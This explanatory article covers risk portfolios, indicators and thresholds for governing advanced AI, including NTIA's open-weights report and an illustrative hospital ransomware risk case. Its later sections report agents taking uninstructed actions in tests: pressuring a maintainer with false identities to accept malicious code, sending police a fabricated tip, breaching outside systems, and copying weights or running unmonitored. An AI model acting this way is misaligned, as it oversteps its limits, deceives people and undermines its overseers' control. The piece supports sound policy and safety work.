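# Risk portfolios, indicators and thresholds for governing advanced AI

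## What risk portfolios, indicators and thresholds are

A risk portfolio is a list of specific ways in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. A government body monitors these risks. Each entry, called a risk case, links a scenario of harm to indicators, thresholds and responses. Indicators are things officials can observe that vary with the size of the risk. Thresholds are the indicator values at which officials must act, or at least consider acting, and responses are the actions open to them at that point. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, proposed this approach in July 2024 while addressing the narrower question of whether the government should stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable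 models.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine its output for any given input. Some developers guard them and let the public use the model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, though most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (They work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.)

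Developers cannot take back model weights once they are published. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central owner who could switch it off. Users run downloaded weights on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them, and they can retrain ("fine-tune") a model for far less than it cost to build. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that limit what users get from a model. Safeguards include trained refusals of dangerous requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and limits on who has access. People also get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly written prompts, but the developer can monitor how those models are used and fix the weakness.

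### The question before NTIA

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. NTIA called for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on July 30. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

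NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares the advantages and disadvantages of three courses. The first, restricting publication, might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who would misuse it, and might slow rival states. It would also slow outside research on safety, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. The second, leaving openness alone or subsidising it, would burden developers least, but would limit the government's ability to understand risks as they developed. The third was to monitor risks and build the capacity to respond. NTIA chose the third, but conceded that monitoring would cost both government and companies money, and that a badly run programme could spend a great deal without reducing risk much.

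Its reason was the state of the evidence. NTIA found too little to conclude that restrictions were appropriate, and too little to conclude that they never would be. What it wanted to know was the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with other tools. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is larger with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
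2. It is larger than the risk from smaller models and from technologies other than AI, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models already in circulation.

The last condition is the hardest to apply because researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results provide a baseline but little information about the next release. The baseline also rises with every release, so each small step in a long series could look harmless. NTIA recognized part of this difficulty, adding that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another.

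Some of the findings are now out of date. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help towards such weapons than the internet already did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. NTIA's answer was to decide in advance what evidence would change the government's mind.

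### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter after the policy options, describes a scheme in which officials collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the evaluation warrants it.

Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, run before or after release. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a legitimate chemist or a malicious one. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. These scores measure only the model's performance. A high score is a reason to suspect uplift, the gain in a person's success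 from having the model, but confirming uplift requires comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without.

For each risk case in the portfolio, NTIA asked the government to keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk. The indicators may be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy a physical material that a plot would need. NTIA wanted the portfolio to include unlikely risks as well as likely ones, and wanted officials to weigh benefits when they set the thresholds.

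A leading indicator changes before the risk it warns of is present. NTIA insisted on such indicators because released weights cannot be recalled, and a restriction works best before the dangerous capability has appeared in any open model. Its main candidate was the performance of closed frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier systems as highly capable general-purpose ones that match or exceed "the most advanced models", a standard that moves as models improve. Open models will probably be able to do later what closed frontier models can do now. NTIA called the interval the "policymaking runway" and expected it to last months or years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the typical lag at only several months, near the lower end of that range. Legislatures seldom pass laws that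 quickly, which is a strong argument for preparing responses in advance.

At the evaluation step, officials compare indicators with thresholds and ask whether the marginal risk in a sector or use warrants intervention. NTIA thought this would require lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers, because the harm depends on how people use a model and how the law allows the government to respond.

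The possible actions range from a ban on all distribution of a model, including hosted access, through a ban on publishing only its weights, to access for vetted researchers or duties on the websites that host model files. NTIA said that restrictions of this kind should require significant evidence of risk. It expected that in many cases the most effective measures would be further downstream, such as controls on dangerous materials, better filters against fraudulent email, and tighter access to sensitive datasets. An appendix to the report gives a worked template. NTIA acknowledged that the United States did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and much of what it recommended was aimed at building that capacity.

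### A measurement, a level and a decision

An indicator is a measurement, a threshold is a level that someone has chosen, and a release rule is a decision about whether, when or to whom a developer may make a model available. People who work with these tools often confuse them, and many disputes about AI thresholds are actually about something else.

Suppose a testing body finds that a model, working unaided, breaks into 34 of 100 simulated company networks. The number of networks breached is an indicator, and 34 is its value. If the government had earlier chosen 30 as the point of concern, 30 is the threshold. A release rule might then forbid publishing the weights of any model that scores above 30, but permit a hosted version with screening for misuse. Better testing might show that the 34 was wrong, but testing alone could not show that 30 was the wrong threshold, because that choice depends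 partly on how much harm people will tolerate in exchange for the benefits. Someone who accepts both numbers may still reject the rule, for instance because an equally capable model is already free to download from another country.

NTIA's report puts the setting of thresholds under the collection of evidence, but the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day puts it under evaluation, where it fits better. Others include the response in the threshold. At a workshop during the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) treated a capability threshold as a capability paired with its countermeasures. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the workshop's write-up, notes that others use the term for the capability alone, and it leaves open what anyone should do when a threshold is crossed.

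NTIA says that the government "should consider intervening" when a threshold is crossed. Access restrictions become an option only if the marginal risks also substantially outweigh the marginal benefit. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds for risk itself should inform decisions but never be the sole basis of a strict rule, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

Thresholds also differ in the kind of indicator they apply to:

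- A compute threshold applies to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 of them counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on stricter duties.
- A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as completing a given kind of cyberattack.
- A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm. An example would be a limit, in percentage points, on how far a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a stated amount of economic damage.

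Indicators further down this list are closer to what people care about but harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter and capabilities as the main trigger, with risk estimates helping to set the capability levels.

The parameter count in Executive Order 14110 shows how a threshold can fail even when the measurement is accurate. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the order's threshold of "tens of billions". Yet, as NTIA noted, it outperformed Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which was well above the threshold, on a number of benchmarks. Training methods had improved, so the threshold no longer separated the models it was meant to separate.

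### Why a government would keep its own

Developers already use systems like this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A government portfolio could seem to duplicate these systems.

The best reason for having a risk threshold is legitimacy. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon. Whether that is acceptable depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions and how to treat uncertainty. Most of the people who would bear the harm are not the company's customers and have no vote on its board. Regulators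 set or recommend such limits in aviation, shipping and nuclear power, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate actors to do so for AI. Legitimacy settles who should choose the acceptable level of risk, but it does not make estimates of that risk more accurate or determine who is best at measuring it.

A government can also look at several developers at once. Each company knows the results of its own unreleased models but little about its rivals'. The policymaking runway is a comparison across companies, so no single developer is well placed to track it. A pattern of minor incidents may also show up only when somebody pools the reports.

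How much a capability matters depends on who wants it and what they still lack, and intelligence agencies may know things about this that they cannot freely share with a company. NTIA expected that monitoring weapons and cyber risks might require specialist agencies to liaise with each other and store what they learned securely. Secrecy also helps governments test models, since developers' models tend to "overfit" to widely circulated tests, but outsiders cannot check secret results.

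Three bodies carry out most of the work described here. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. The US centre, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and writes voluntary guidance, some of it with the National Security Agency, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026. The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents from developers.

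The American centre shows how much the case for a government role depends on which government it is. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to both that story and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the President could bring the centre money and attention. An elected President has a fair claim to decide how much risk the country accepts, but not what a test found. If the same office influences both, outsiders cannot tell whether a reassuring result reflects what was measured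 or a decision to accept the risk.

### Beyond open weights

NTIA wrote only about open-weight models. Later schemes apply the same tools to frontier models however developers release them. The EU's rules and US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 both cover closed and open models. Under the order, the government asks developers for early access to powerful new models.

The developer of a closed model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model, so it can still correct for a threshold set somewhat too high. With open weights, the decision before release is the last one the developer controls. Tse and colleagues conclude that the thresholds that trigger scrutiny before release should be more conservative for open models than for closed ones. They also report that, more than two years after NTIA's proposal, nobody has articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

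## How a government body builds and keeps its list of risks

NTIA asked officials to record leading indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk. This would be hard to do for "AI-enabled cyberattack", which covers both a teenager defacing a school website and a foreign intelligence service shutting down a power grid. No single measurement would be very useful for tracking both. A usable risk case needs a scenario narrow enough that people could agree afterwards whether it had happened.

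### What one risk case contains

Safety managers in other industries keep risk registers, which are similar to NTIA's portfolio. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standards behind these registers and the difficulties AI poses for them. The standards separate the source of a risk (for instance, a model's skill at finding software flaws) from the event it may lead to, the controls against that event, and the consequences. A good register also records the assumptions behind each entry, how the risk was identified, and a history of changes.

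The assumptions behind an entry can become false as AI changes. An entry written when models only answered questions assumes that a person has to act on the answer. That is no longer true of AI agents, which take actions themselves in pursuit of a goal. Officials are more likely to notice such a change if the entry states its assumptions.

Each entry also needs an owner and a review date. The owner is a named official who keeps the entry current and can get the responses carried out. If an entry has no owner, nobody is responsible for noticing when an indicator passes its threshold.

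The entry below is illustrative. Every detail in it is invented, including the thresholds.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group locks the patient records of a regional hospital and demands a ransom. |
| Who causes the harm | A handful of people with some money and basic computing skills, but no expert hacker. |
| Step 1: getting in | The group exploits a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. By studying a newly published fix, the model could work out the flaw and write an attack. Indicator: median time from the release of a fix to a working attack, in tests. |
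| Step 2: spreading | The group moves from the first machine to the servers that hold records and backups. The model could do the work of the missing expert. Indicator: share of simulated hospital networks that the model takes over unaided. |
| Step 3: locking the records | The group encrypts the records and deletes the backups. The model adds little, because criminals already sell software for this. Indicator: share of hospitals that keep backups offline, from a yearly survey. |
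| Step 4: getting paid | The group negotiates and moves the money. The model could run many negotiations at once but cannot easily hide payments. Indicator: ransom payments that banks and currency exchanges report. |
| Existing controls | Hospitals install fixes within about 30 days. Hosted models refuse most requests for attack code, though nobody knows how well the refusals hold against a patient user. |
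| Thresholds | Officials must consider a response if the time in step 1 falls below the time a typical hospital takes to install a fix, or if the share in step 2 passes 25 per cent. |
| Possible responses | Early access to the model for makers of hospital software; money for offline backups; screening of users who ask for attack code; a delay in publishing weights. |
| Owner | The head of the ransomware team at the national cyber agency, with a deputy in the health department. |
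| Review | Every three months, and within two weeks of a successful attack or a new top score in step 1 or 2. |
| Assumptions | Simulated networks resemble real ones. The group attacks one hospital at a time. |

Breaking the scenario into steps helps officials see which one to monitor. Suppose the group breaks in on half of its attempts, spreads through one in five of the networks it enters, locks the records in nine out of ten of those, and gets paid by half of the victims. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 gives 4.5 successes per 100 attempts. A model that raises the success rate at spreading from 20 to 60 per cent triples the total to 13.5. A model that makes the locking perfect raises it only to 5, so an indicator for locking could reach its maximum while the risk rose only slightly.

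The calculation leaves out how many groups attempt the crime. If a model lets ten times as many try, the harm rises about tenfold, even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed. Tests of the model cannot detect that increase, so officials would need societal indicators of the sort NTIA wanted, such as how widely people use a system.

Engineers have several methods for finding the steps. In a fishbone diagram, they start from the harm and work backwards through its possible causes. A hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For an agent with a task, "more" raises the question of what happens if the agent does more than its operator asked. Ziosi and colleagues caution that these methods were designed for bounded, predictable systems, and that working backwards works poorly for risks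 such as competition between developers, where effects feed back into their causes.

Past incidents, which public databases now collect, are another source of scenarios. Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they hold the events that attracted the most attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe. They also cannot include types of incident that have not yet happened.

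### Broad lists and narrow ones

Someone still has to decide which scenarios to include in the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm with a system, whereas a malfunction is harm from the system that its user did not intend. Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI across a society, often without a single failure as the cause. The grouping is useful because the remedies differ. Screening users, for example, does nothing about malfunctions. But the three groups are only headings, and the hospital case would be one of dozens of entries under misuse.

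NTIA asked for unlikely risks and "sociotechnical" ones, meaning harms that depend on how people and institutions use a technology, and did not sort risks by cause. Its example indicators included measurements of racial bias and of confabulation, in which a model makes up facts. Unlikely risks belong on such a list because the aim is to decide on responses in advance, and officials have the least practice responding to events that have never happened.

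A government can also limit its list to one domain, such as cyberattacks. It can then give the work to an agency that already employs the experts, and many of the indicators can be tested, for example by checking whether a model can break into a practice network. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' own safety frameworks also concentrate on capabilities, and give less systematic attention to how people deploy a model and what they connect it to.

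Officials cannot measure many of the risks on a broad list. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability-based criteria poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Such a risk may stay on the list for years without an indicator, and outsiders may assume because it is listed that someone is monitoring it. Ziosi and colleagues also warn, drawing on earlier work on risk taxonomies, that long lists can convey "a misleading sense of completeness". A narrow list avoids these problems but misses any risk it does not name. It also gives developers an incentive to argue that their product falls outside the named category.

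Monitoring a risk takes staff, tests and access to models, which is far more work than the afternoon it takes to name one. An office with little money could keep a long list, monitor a few entries closely, and mark the rest "no indicator yet", with a date for review. That label has to be honest and public, or the long list will falsely reassure people, as its critics fear.

### What a cyber-only list missed in 2026

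Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, in effect created a risk list with one domain, cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government measures these capabilities against a classified benchmark, then asks participating developers for early access to the models that meet the threshold.

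The incidents that became public that summer and autumn came largely from agents doing things nobody had told them to do. According to a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and about half of these incidents reached an outside party. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, puts the true number above 80 based on a personal tally. The outside parties included Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme.

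The UK AI Security Institute saw the same behaviour in its tests in July. It gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and they took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an op-ed that recounts the tests, rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do.

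A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a company when asked, but in these incidents it mattered whether the model would do so unasked. Risk managers call this a propensity, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists propensities as a source of risk alongside capabilities. A defender of the order could fairly reply that a good cyber benchmark might well have flagged many of these models anyway, since breaking in takes cyber skill. But the order provides for government access shortly before release, and these agents acted while developers were still training or testing them. Some of the conduct also needed no hacking. In July one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says concerned an unsolved homicide.

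Parts of the government were already looking at the wider problem. On 14 May, some weeks before the order, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice that accompanied the workshop's report, lists harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. The order's narrow scope was therefore a choice, made when a broader description of the problem was available.

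### Whether "control incident" is a new risk case

In October three agencies gave the problem a name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The abbreviation "SI" appears because, as ExecutiveGov explains, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they would previously have written "artificial intelligence".)

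An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. A near-miss stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but a control incident can also involve an agent moving machinery, contacting strangers or spending money without authority.

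This fills in about half the fields of a risk case. The agencies have described an event precisely enough to count its occurrences, and have said who causes it. They have also identified some of the important steps, such as an agent copying model weights or finding a way to run a model unmonitored. Counts of incidents and near-misses could serve as indicators, and near-misses are more valuable because they can accumulate before anyone is hurt.

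The agencies have not supplied a common scale or a level at which the government would act. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each operator to set its own indicators and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. One company may record as a near-miss what another records as an incident, so adding their counts together would mean little. The operator also carries out the responses, such as shutting down the agents involved and checking that containment works before restarting. Responsibility for collecting reports is loosely assigned too. According to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review, operators should voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with both CAISSI, the US testing centre at NIST, and the NSA's own AI security centre.

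The TechRadar piece objects that the definition leaves too much out. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident. This exclusion is reasonable for a risk portfolio, because an agent that leaves its task unprompted needs different indicators and remedies from one that follows an attacker's instructions, and a single count of both would obscure which problem was growing. The exclusion creates a gap only if no other entry covers hijacked agents. Most hijackings would probably still qualify as cybersecurity incidents under the older federal definition, which covers unauthorised threats to information systems, but officials would have to separate them from the other incidents in that category.

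NIST is considering adding a part on AI misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its main incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Eurasia Review op-ed proposes a standard near-miss record that gives the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. Officials could then compare reports from different companies without relying on each company's view of what was serious.

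### Staff, money and access

Near-miss reports are useful only if the office receiving them has staff to read them. The Associated Press puts the budget of CAISI, the American centre, at about an eighth of the UK institute's, and CAISI gets $10 million a year. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it. A successor resigned after a few months, and as of 8 November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

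Funding is of little use to a government body without access to the models. NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable closed models and, where it has the authority, require them. But American testers still depend heavily on what companies agree to. So do the private evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, since the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them.

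Access to the model may not be enough for testing agents either. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. Testers need a record of every step the agent took. An office watching for control incidents would need such records from the developer's own training runs, and the developer would probably be very reluctant to share them.

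The American and British bodies differ most visibly in what they publish. The UK institute reported its July tests on 4 August. That same month, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. The centre did help to write the October practices, but readers cannot learn from guidance how a given model behaved. There are good reasons to keep test questions private, and NIST launched a testing programme in July that uses withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov. Those reasons do not apply to the list of risks. If its titles and review dates are public, outsiders can point out what is missing.

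How often to review an entry depends on how quickly the facts change and how late they become known. With open models only months behind closed ones, a yearly review could miss the whole period in which a restriction would have worked, so three months seems a sensible maximum interval for the entries that matter most. Even quarterly reviews can miss incidents that come to light late. TechRadar reports that the false tip to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. An official who counted breaches at the end of June would have recorded one too few. Owners therefore have to correct earlier entries, and the register needs a change history so that others can see the corrections.

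### Independence from the White House and from the standard-setter

Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI reported informally to the White House. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The hope that closeness to the President will bring the centre money and attention deserves some weight, because such a small office is easy to ignore and its warnings can protect people only if they reach decision-makers. The arrangement was also too new in November to judge by its results. But the centre could have influence without an informal arrangement. A written reporting line, with a duty to publish findings before or alongside its advice, would bring it just as close to the President. It would also leave a record of what the centre found, so critics who fear softened findings could check for later changes.

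Who controls the list also affects what is on it. President Trump has put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a matter of national security, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lose out. NTIA wanted these sociotechnical risks in the portfolio. The President has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers, which could put some of those risks back on the list.

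The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, focuses on a different weakness. Under the June order, the Director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. Because the process is secret, outside experts cannot catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The assessors would check the evaluation, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud-computing services in a similar way.

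These laboratories have staff with security clearances and facilities suited to classified work. Their contracts restrict outside jobs, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The Federation concedes that another layer takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time may be the harder problem, because the order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and a second team has to either work within that period or lengthen it. The right people may also not be free, even with a contract in place.

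The proposed separation is also incomplete. The Department of Defense sponsors the laboratories that the Federation names, and the NSA is part of that department. The assessors would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would be checking the work of an agency within their own sponsor. This is still better than no check, since a second team can find a faulty test whoever funds it. But it would not change the scope of the list. The Federation wants to preserve the order's original goals, so its assessors could confirm that a model's cyber score was accurate without anyone having examined what the model does when it works on a task unsupervised.

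## Indicators: what can be watched and how early it warns

A model's score on a cybersecurity test comes late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Officials who want earlier warning have to watch something else, such as the size of a planned training run, which is a less precise indicator of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares indicators by when their values become known, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them.

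Officials can ask less of a developer who learns only after release that a rule applies, because it is then too late to choose the training data with more care. Outside checks matter because companies have an obvious interest in deciding that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to a New York AI policy that let companies make this judgement themselves. Many published nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies were breaking the rule or were exempt from it.

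### Six kinds of indicator

| Indicator | What it measures | When it becomes available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and model size | The resources that go into a model | Before training, from the developer's plans | Better training methods; small specialised models; how people use the model |
| Test results | What a model can do under test conditions | During and after training | Abilities the testers failed to draw out; what people will attempt |
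| Safeguard performance | How well refusals, filters and security hold | In tests before release, then continuously for hosted models | Attacks nobody has tried; almost everything once the weights are public |
| Adoption | How many people and firms use or depend on a model | After release | Misuse by a few people; private use of downloaded weights |
| Physical materials | How easily someone could get what a plot needs besides a model | At any time | Harms that need only software |
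| Incident reports | Harm that has happened, and near-misses | After something has gone wrong | Whatever nobody notices or reports |

Test results are most useful when the test matches a step in a scenario of harm. The invented hospital case depended partly on how quickly an attacker could turn a published software fix into a working attack. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, measured something very close to that. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 produced working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For Firefox, this result would have crossed a threshold set at the point where attackers move faster than updates.

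Test results also go out of date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an audit finding may mislead within days or weeks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Officials could do the same with scores in a risk register, where a two-year-old score otherwise looks the same as a new one.

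Adoption matters most for systemic risks, since it determines how many people a fault could reach. The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI, the kind of use also matters, because a model that screens job applicants can do harm with far fewer users than a chatbot. Adoption is a poor indicator of misuse risk, because honest users add little to the danger, however many there are, and one criminal group might be enough to cause harm.

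Unlike the other indicators, the availability of physical materials has nothing to do with any model. NTIA suggested tracking it for threats that require both AI and such materials. Officials could, for instance, send test orders to suppliers of a controlled chemical and record how many ship it without checking the buyer. The results would not warn of progress in AI, but they would help officials judge how much harm a new capability could do if it arrived tomorrow. They would also point to a remedy that works regardless of who publishes the model.

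Incident reports arrive later than other indicators, but they can reveal a risk that nobody had listed. Their main weakness is underreporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with bad reactions to vaccines. A rising count may therefore reflect more harm or only better reporting. Confidentiality can encourage people to report, and NASA collects confidential accounts of safety incidents on behalf of the US aviation regulator. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues would require reports from developers, invite them from users, and start with a tightly defined set of harms so that trivial reports do not overwhelm officials.

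Someone also has to be paid to review the reports. The US cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports. The US AI testing centre could afford only a very modest version of such a system.

### Pairing a danger sign with a test of the safeguards

A high score on a hacking test matters less if criminals cannot access the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes setting thresholds in pairs. Each pair has one threshold for a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well the protections work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must have reached its own.

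A risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that society is willing to accept, links the indicator threshold to the control threshold. Fixing any two of the three determines the third. If a developer cannot meet the control threshold, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it can.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Its developer must then maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. The level comes from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its model weights. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level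 3 at the time.

A risk model has to connect those numbers. Here is one way it could work, with invented figures:

- Experts judge that criminals who stole the weights would have a 10 per cent chance of causing $500 million in damage within a year. To keep the overall chance below 1 per cent, the yearly chance of theft must stay below 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Level 3 is good enough if it holds theft below that.
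- The developer's next model scores 80 per cent, and the experts now put the chance of damage after a theft at 40 per cent. The chance of theft must fall below 2.5 per cent, because 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01. Level 3 may no longer do.
- The developer of the original model publishes its weights. Criminals no longer need to steal anything, so the chance of damage is the full 10 per cent, ten times the tolerance.

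If a developer publishes a model, no control indicator can lower the risk, so the developer can limit only the model's capability. On these figures, a developer could publish only a model that gave criminals less than a 1 per cent chance of doing the damage. This calculation underlies Tse and colleagues' view that open models need more conservative thresholds.

The safeguards released with open weights have been weak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task and the testers asked again. A later open model, Kimi K3, helped British and American testers develop attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder.

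The example also leaves out criminals who misuse the hosted version without stealing anything. Campos and colleagues suggest a separate control indicator for them, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get past the safeguards. They add a third kind of indicator for models capable of causing harm on their own, for which the developer would need positive evidence that the model will not do so. They acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong assurance of this.

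The experts' 10 per cent is the weak point. Campos and colleagues would build the test around such judgements from the start. Experts in a Delphi survey, which collects estimates over several rounds, could identify the hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a gang's odds of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A score on that test would have a stated real-world meaning, which most benchmark scores lack. Campos and colleagues concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which builds on their work, asks developers to justify each pair with a risk model. Even rough figures would be useful, because whoever sets the threshold then has to name the protection that makes a dangerous capability acceptable.

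### Training compute, the cheapest early indicator

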